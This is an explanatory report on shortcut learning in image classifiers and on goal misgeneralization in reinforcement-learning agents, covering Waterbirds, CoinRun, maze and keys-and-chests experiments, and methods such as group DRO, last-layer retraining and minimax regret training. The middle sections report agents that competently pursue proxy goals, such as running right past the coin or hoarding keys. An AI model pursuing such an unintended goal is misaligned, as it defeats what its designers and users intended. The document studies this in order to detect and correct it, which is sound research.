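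1. Take a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(step size × loss), so that a large loss raises the weight more.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, making the adjustment larger if its group has a larger weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and the first example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to about 0.29, and the other three fall to about 0.24. Over many examples, the groups with high losses come to influence the network most.

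The method helps little if the network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, even if the network still fails on new pictures from that group. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this in two ways. One was to penalise large values of the network's adjustable numbers 10,000 times more strongly than usual. The other was to stop after a single pass through the training data instead of 300.

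| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Both restraints helped group DRO but made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every image gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones. After one pass through the training data, the network from ordinary training correctly classified only 6.7% of its worst group, close to the 0% that a rule based only on the background would get.

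The model was still less accurate on new pictures from small groups than on their training pictures, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant chosen by tuning. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the smaller group's loss further. With the strong penalty, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

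With settings chosen from a wider search, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Drawing examples from all four groups equally often reached 88.0%, so most of the gain on Waterbirds came from giving the rare groups more influence. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training. If the networks were used on birds in their usual surroundings, the ordinary one would make fewer mistakes.

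Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but not for new images once the network is in use. In Waterbirds, each training image must be labelled with its background as well as the kind of bird, so someone has to suspect before training that the network might rely on the background.

Inexact labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the shortcut was gender. In one experiment they replaced the gender labels with lipstick labels and added four distracting attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% under ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

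### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network differently, which would be unnecessary if an ordinary network had already learned to recognise the birds. To test whether it had, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each on pictures with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

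| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data had no pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network did badly on such pictures, but with the background removed it could tell the birds apart almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds.

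Worst-group accuracy may not measure shortcut learning alone. The network in the last row saw no backgrounds while it learned the bird task, yet it scored only 75.2% on pictures that had them. Part of a low score may therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird rather than a learned link between water and waterbirds.

The network can recognise a bird and still give the wrong answer because of how it is structured. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

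A hypothetical network has two features. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. The network answers "waterbird" when the weighted sum of the features is positive. If the bird feature has weight 1 and the background feature has weight 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. On a grey background, the same bird scores 1, and the network classifies it correctly. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.2 corrects the error on land without changing either feature.

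Real networks have far more features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that they behave similarly on Waterbirds. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background. The networks had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight compared with the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

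1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Discard the last layer and leave the earlier layers as they are.
3. Build a small balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and choosing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random choices, and average the resulting weights.

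Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Once they had computed the features, Kirichenko and colleagues could train a new last layer on 1.2 million pictures in minutes on a single graphics processor.

This method needs group labels only on the validation set, the separate images that developers use to choose settings, and not on the training images. The Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200 images and is unusually helpful because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds. It contains well over 100 waterbirds on land, more than the training set does.

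### When the last layer is not enough

The networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the intended feature, which was harder to recognise.

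When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on pictures whose halves conflicted. Training a new last layer still recovered the intended feature when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but not reliably when it showed cars or trucks. When the digit matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, the researchers could recover the intended feature in every version.

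Networks can also lose useful information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The last layer's weights are an important part of the problem on Waterbirds, but changing them cannot restore a feature that earlier layers have discarded.

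Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of objects from nine broad ImageNet classes. A classifier built on an existing ImageNet network was right 92% of the time with objects on a black background, but 86% with objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. Training the last layer on pictures with swapped backgrounds improved both scores.

### Working with fewer group labels

Group labels are expensive, so researchers have long tried to do without them. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents an early attempt. It trains one network, treats the training images that this network gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second network. The method still uses group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with the other methods on Waterbirds:

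| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Every image | To choose settings | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | None | To choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9% |

The difference between the last two is too small to matter much, because the details of training can shift the result by much more. Ordinary training scored 60.0% with Sagawa and colleagues' usual settings but 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

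Researchers also can't always count on having a balanced validation set. If this one had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would change the accuracy for that group by seven points. Delzer and Bender tested several remedies with few images and a very strong correlation in both the training and validation data. They found that choosing settings became unreliable because the rare groups had so few validation examples.

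They ran the methods that need group labels both with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, the tool that had exposed the aeroplane padding. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal, which is when developers would most need it.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not need group labels, improved results most consistently. It makes small changes to training pictures that reverse the network's answer, then adds the changed pictures to the training data to break the spurious correlation. The study's findings call for caution because Bender also led the work that introduced this method, and because the study applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

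Claims that a newer method needs "no group labels" also require checking. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) sorts methods into those that train on group labels, those that use them only to choose settings, and those that do not use them. *ProME* (2026) needs no group labels on its training images, but it also fits a group-balanced last layer, which requires some way of telling the groups apart.

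*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports 90.81% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group annotations, close to group DRO's 91.4%. The two scores are not a comparison of the training methods alone, because the 2026 work started from a different pretrained network, a vision transformer.

Most of these methods still need some pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do without even those. Their method compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and measures how strongly each number correlates with the label. During training, it adds the most random noise to the most strongly correlated numbers. The classifier has to give the right answer despite the noise, so it learns to depend less on those numbers.

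The method works only if the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the intended feature does, which Pal and colleagues state as their core hypothesis. The hypothesis would be false if a number representing the bird's shape had the strongest correlation, and the method would then add the most noise to the feature the designers wanted. Pal and colleagues report that accuracy does not fall when the data contain no shortcut, because the noise makes the classifier less sensitive to a feature without removing it.

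In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) hide the parts of a picture that most support a network's answer, then train the network on both the original and the altered picture so that it learns to use the remaining evidence. They report better accuracy on several versions of ImageNet. The hidden part may be either a goose's head or the lake behind it, so the method encourages the network to use more cues but does not distinguish intended features from shortcuts.

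A method that scores well on Waterbirds may not work on other shortcuts. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that a method can do well on Waterbirds by correcting only for the known background groups. In a real collection, developers may not know which groups to correct for.

### Swapped backgrounds and vision-language models

Developers who suspect that a classifier relies on the background can label where the animal is instead of which group each picture belongs to. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), an annotator marked the bird in 287 Waterbirds pictures, which took a little over four hours. The researchers trained a detector on these pictures to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest of the training data, so that a program could swap the backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds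 is similar to randomising the photographs of Dietterich's insects, except that it happens after the pictures are taken. It would not help with a shortcut on the animal itself.

The same researchers also tested Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model that accepts pictures and written questions together. They asked it to sort Waterbirds pictures into landbirds and waterbirds. They then gave it pictures from Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in which the test pictures swap the backgrounds each breed has in training.

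Such a model can answer the question without training on Waterbirds, so it may not have learned that dataset's 95% correlation. If it relies on the background, it may have learned to do so from the much larger collection of pictures and text it was trained on, where ducks presumably also appear mostly near water.

The researchers told the model in both prompts to ignore the background, so the test measures whether the model can do so when instructed. A user who has not thought of the background would not give that instruction. Asking about the same birds with and without the instruction, on both matching and conflicting backgrounds, would show how much the model relies on the background by default and how much the instruction helps.

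## The CoinRun agent that runs to the right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent usually missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

A classifier that relies on the background gives a wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent still plays well, jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies, but uses these skills to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They would have called it a capability failure if the agent had got stuck or died at the first obstacle. The agent pursues a proxy goal, meaning one that led to reward in training although the reward was given for something else.

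### Actor and critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent sees a situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's network to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without giving it the right answer for each input. The rule that links situations to actions is called the agent's policy.

A CoinRun agent is rewarded only when it reaches the coin, often long after the jumps that got it there. The training algorithm in these experiments, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this delay with two networks that share their early layers. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. After training, the actor plays the game without the critic.

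The critic gives distant rewards slightly less weight than near ones. Langosco and colleagues multiplied a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a coin worth 10 counts for 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, from 100 steps away. A critic that has learned the game should therefore give higher estimates as the agent gets closer to the coin.

### Training with the coin on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have not practised on. A program generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

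The original game always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so testing an agent on newly generated levels could not reveal whether it had only learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and trained it on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

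They also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a collection of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The network and training algorithm could therefore learn to pursue the coin, but they needed levels in which going right and going to the coin earned different rewards.

A small share of such examples does not always help this much. In Waterbirds the share was 5%, and the network still relied on the background after ordinary training. But that 5% was only 240 photographs, which the network could memorise one by one. Thousands of game levels are harder to memorise, which may partly explain the difference.

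### How completely the agent ignored the coin

Langosco and colleagues' measurements suggest that the sight of the coin had some influence on the agent's path, even when the agent was trained only with the coin at the end. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so they estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. The agent missed it less often than this. Their statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", which many summaries repeat, therefore seems too strong.

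Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, reached it in 55.50%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

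Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The simple program lacked this skill, so their comparison cannot show whether the agent's advantage came from skill or from attraction to the coin. The invisible-coin comparison is better suited to showing this, if the policy it assumes plays equally well in other respects. The two teams used different baselines, so their scores are not directly comparable.

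In one level that Armstrong and colleagues examined, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind it, so any attraction to the coin was evidently weak.

### The wall test

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, since the coin in training was always next to a tall wall. Both proxy goals would explain its behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues tested the critic and the actor separately to find out what it had learned.

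The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Heatmaps of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The heatmaps are weaker evidence than the estimates, because the researchers could not reliably tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate.

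To test the actor, the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through it, every time. In a typical run, however, the critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

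The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. During training, the coin ended the level at the wall, so the agent never encountered the space beyond the wall, and training did not force the two networks to be consistent there. At test time, the critic no longer affected the agent's actions. A researcher who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

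The test does not show whether the actor had a goal of getting as far right as possible or just a habit of moving right in almost any situation. Either would take the agent through a permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour, but they tested it in a simple grid world, not in CoinRun.

### Cheese in the corner

In a second game, a mouse moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved it during testing, the mouse still went to the corner.

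They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer marked the exact location of the cheese in training. However, heading for the corner still usually brought the mouse close to the cheese.

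A mouse that goes to the corner may not have learned to detect cheese, or its network may detect cheese but give more weight to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) provides evidence for the second possibility. The researchers found channels, or sets of values inside the network, that tracked the cheese's location. They replaced these values with ones recorded in a different maze to see whether the mouse would go to where the cheese was in that maze.

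This was harder when the place was far from the route to the top right corner. When the replacement values came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually still went to the top right. As with the Waterbirds networks, the network contained the intended feature, but the shortcut often had more influence.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent could not rely on the line's position. They then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem, which matched the training goal in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it in shape. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

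Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to seek yellow things, it did well. Every line in training was yellow, so the agent could not have learned from the reward whether the goal was yellow things or lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) investigated why the agent followed colour. They noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. The shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

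The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They could therefore train more than 1,000 agents, whereas most experiments of this kind use a few. In the first set, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, each with different random starting values and training levels. Most of them chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead.

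They propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow object appears in two of the grids. The table shows which grids each object would be visible in on a black background.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
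| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. If it relies on the green grid, it cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. A person watching would conclude that it prefers yellow. If the same agent is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both and may choose the line.

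To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on mazes with black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The group split roughly evenly, and many agents showed no strong preference. Those that chose green over red also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. But differences in the first choice accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second, so something else must also have affected the agents' choices.

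They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The agents differed only in their random starting values and the levels generated for them, so a developer who trained a single agent could have got the one that preferred the gem by chance.

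Given these results, the 89% figure is weak evidence that agents follow colour rather than shape. The original agents did choose the gem, but they might have chosen differently if the test line had been green.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in another maze, where shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in red, blue or black. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and recorded which object it reached first. Both teams used convolutional networks and PPO, so these alone do not determine which feature an agent will follow.

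Brown and Young also asked whether an agent's choices in unfamiliar mazes are consistent. They gave each object a score and assumed that:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between these objects.

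The order of training also affected what the agents learned. Agents that had learned to find one object still tended to pursue its colour and shape after training on a second object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young propose a simple model of this, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the total is high enough. If the required total is 2 and colour and shape are equally easy to learn, training on a black cross raises "black" and "cross" to 1 each. A red cross then starts with a value of 1 because of its shape, so training on it only has to add 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". An agent trained on red crosses from the start would have reached 1 for "red". The agent trained first on black crosses will therefore be less attracted to other red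 objects, although it finds red crosses just as well.

In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, and could then use it to predict the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one set of random starting values, which is a limitation because these values mattered a lot in the earlier colour experiments.

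### Keys and chests

In the cheese and coin games, the proxy goal was a place. Langosco and colleagues also tried a game in which the proxy goal was a step towards the real one. The agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

A training maze might have four keys and eight chests. The agent should collect every key, because each one opens a chest. If a test maze has eight keys and four chests, the agent needs only four keys, and collecting the others wastes time. But the trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many it had collected.

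The agent still opened chests, which was the rewarded goal, but Langosco and colleagues describe its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it received a reward.

Shah and colleagues observed a similar failure with shields. Their agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster hit it. It could pick up shields for protection. In training, each game lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

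### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

The most direct remedy is to train on levels in which the proxy goal and the real goal conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such levels an agent needs. They built three grid games: one in which cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, one in which it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They trained agents with no conflicting levels and with shares ranging from 0.001% to 10%.

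The share of conflicting levels that agents needed in training varied between games. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, but only about 1% in the dish game.

Ordinary training can neglect rare levels because it optimizes average reward. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 10. If we ignore the delay in reaching the cheese, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average reward of 0.99. Training seldom finds the best policy and could easily stop at one this close to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this point, but they show only that the failure is possible, not how often it will happen.

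Their alternative uses regret:

regret in a level = best possible reward − reward the agent obtains

The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in 990 mazes and 1 in the other 10. In minimax regret training, a second program, called the adversary, chooses levels with high regret for the agent to practise on. Here the adversary would choose the 10 mazes where going to the corner earns nothing. The researchers prove that if training gets close enough to the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's reward will also be close to the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

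The method resembles group DRO, except that the adversary needs only the regret, not group labels. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would work less well, because some levels are impossible. An agent gets no reward in those levels whatever it does, but its regret is also zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. One stored and reused high-regret levels, while the other also made altered copies of them. In the corner game, both worked when only 1% of levels were conflicting. When it had a program that calculated the best possible reward in each maze, the second kind worked in all three games at every share of conflicting levels tested, down to 0.001%.

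Such a program will not exist for most real tasks. A more realistic version estimated the best possible reward from the best result the agent had achieved in that level. In keys and chests, the agent seldom did well in conflicting levels by chance, so this estimate was too low and understated the regret. The adversary that altered levels then did worse than ordinary training.

Minimax regret training also requires a way to produce conflicting levels and a correct reward on those levels, and a developer may lack either. The developer does not have to know in advance which levels are conflicting. When the training mix contained no conflicting levels, an adversary could still succeed if it could create one by altering a level, for example by moving the cheese. It could not have helped if every available level had the cheese in the corner.

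### One choice by a human

Armstrong and colleagues, who include researchers at the company Aligned AI, tried to manage without any reward on the new levels. Their method, ACE, stands for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". Concept extrapolation means extending an idea learned in training, such as what earns a reward, to situations where the training data no longer settle what it means. For CoinRun, they proceeded as follows:

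1. They trained an agent in the usual way with the coin at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from its first 50 time steps in each, without receiving any reward.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
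4. A person could look at one image that scored highly under each candidate and choose the right one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

They also tested a version that skipped the human choice and used the average of the two candidates as its reward. Each agent played 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
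|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent with standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent. They compare each agent's margin over the program that only moves right, which was 16.20 percentage points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. Compared directly, ACE's rate of reaching the coin was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's. They also saw ACE turn back for a coin in the same situation in which the standard agent stayed at the wall, which is good evidence that its goal had changed.

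The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, because the agent still failed to reach the coin in 28% of the levels. Some of those levels may have been too difficult for any agent, but the paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so readers cannot tell how much better an agent could do. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

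CoinRun is an easy case for this approach because the reward has two obvious explanations. In a more complicated task, many explanations might fit the training rewards. The algorithm might not produce the intended one, and then a person could not choose it.

### Preferences from GPT-4

A language model can replace the human judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the cheese maze. They paused training two thirds of the way through, gave the model a description of the game and 300 records of the agent's paths, and asked how the training might lead the agent to fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

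The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its paths. They used about 1,800 pairs and showed each in both orders, because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever path came second. They used these preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a path is. The agent went back to the original mazes for the last third of its training and received its rewards from this network.

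They repeated the experiment with ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. For seven of the sizes, the agent earned more reward than an ordinary agent in fully random mazes, and for the other three it earned about the same. The improvement was largest at size 4.

At size 1 there was no gain because the cheese was always in the corner, so every path to the cheese was also a path to the corner. Even a perfect reward model would have given the same score for seeking either one in those mazes. Any method of this kind has the same limit, because better rewards can correct a proxy goal only if the agent sometimes trains in situations where the proxy goal leads it away from the real one.

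Nait El Barj and Sautory present the method as suitable when developers cannot change the training environment. The agent received no training in the random mazes, but they had to run it there to collect the paths for GPT-4. The method therefore still needs access to mazes with the cheese elsewhere, though not to the true reward in them.

### Asking a mentor for help

Another possibility is to leave the training alone and have the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

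The researchers first made the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain, for example when none of its possible actions had a high probability. They tried five measures of uncertainty over 1,000 levels. With each measure, the agent collected more coins, even when it rarely asked.

However, the agent mostly asked for help too late. It usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding that nothing happened, and seldom when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. In this game the delay only wastes time, but in a task where mistakes do lasting damage, help that late would be of little use.

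Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help when software detected something unusual, either in the picture on the screen or in the values in a late layer of the agent's network. Both methods worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and using the network's values worked better than using the picture. But asking at random moments worked about as well as these methods and clearly better than asking when uncertain. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor has a chance to guide the agent to the coin before it runs past.

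To find out how well a request strategy could do, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the mentor. One received the picture and the other received the late-layer values. Both did much better than all the earlier methods. The picture network called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when there was none. The late-layer network called 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one. It tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

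Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal values do not represent the coin at all, which would explain why a misplaced coin did not make the agent uncertain. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a network that can do well by detecting ledges is less likely to use any information it receives about the coin. Earlier layers might also contain information that is missing from the late layer. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect whether a coin is in view from each layer's values.

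The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the invisible-coin comparison, in which seeing the coin seemed to have a small effect on the agent's path. The two teams trained their agents separately, so each could be right about its own agent. The maze network is a clearer contrast, since it did track the cheese. An alarm that monitors the network's internals could work for an agent like that, but not for one that has discarded the feature it was supposed to follow.

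### Policies that people can read

Researchers would not need tests like these if they could see directly which features a policy uses. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about the input that ends in an action, so a person can read the whole policy.

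The case study used a small grid in which the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had learned to get through this particular layout rather than to look for the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree.

They call this goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing another goal. By Langosco and colleagues' distinction, getting stuck is closer to a capability failure. The example does show that a developer can find a shortcut before testing the agent on a changed layout, and without a mentor or new rewards. However, finding the shortcut does not remove it. A tree that had to play CoinRun from pixels would also probably be much harder to read.

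## Language models that answer from surface cues

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of text, usually by predicting missing words or the next word. This stage is called pretraining, and further training on a narrower task is called fine-tuning. A shortcut in text may be a single word, the grammar of a sentence or the length of an answer. Researchers can test for a shortcut by writing sentences in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

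### Sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A standard collection for this task, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. Each pair has the label "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "contradiction" or "neutral". The researchers suspected that networks fail on pairs like this one:

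- Premise: "The actor was paid by the judge."
- Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge."

The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. The shortcut rule is to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, so it gives the wrong answer here. It would give the right answer if the actor and the judge swapped places in the premise.

In the MNLI training data, the rule applies to 2,419 pairs and is right for 2,158 of them, or 89%. About half of the exceptions have a negation such as "don't" in the premise only, so a network could learn those separately and keep the rule.

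McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30,000 such pairs. The premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. The pairs cover three forms of the rule. The hypothesis reuses words from anywhere in the premise, an unbroken run of its words, or a complete clause. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept".

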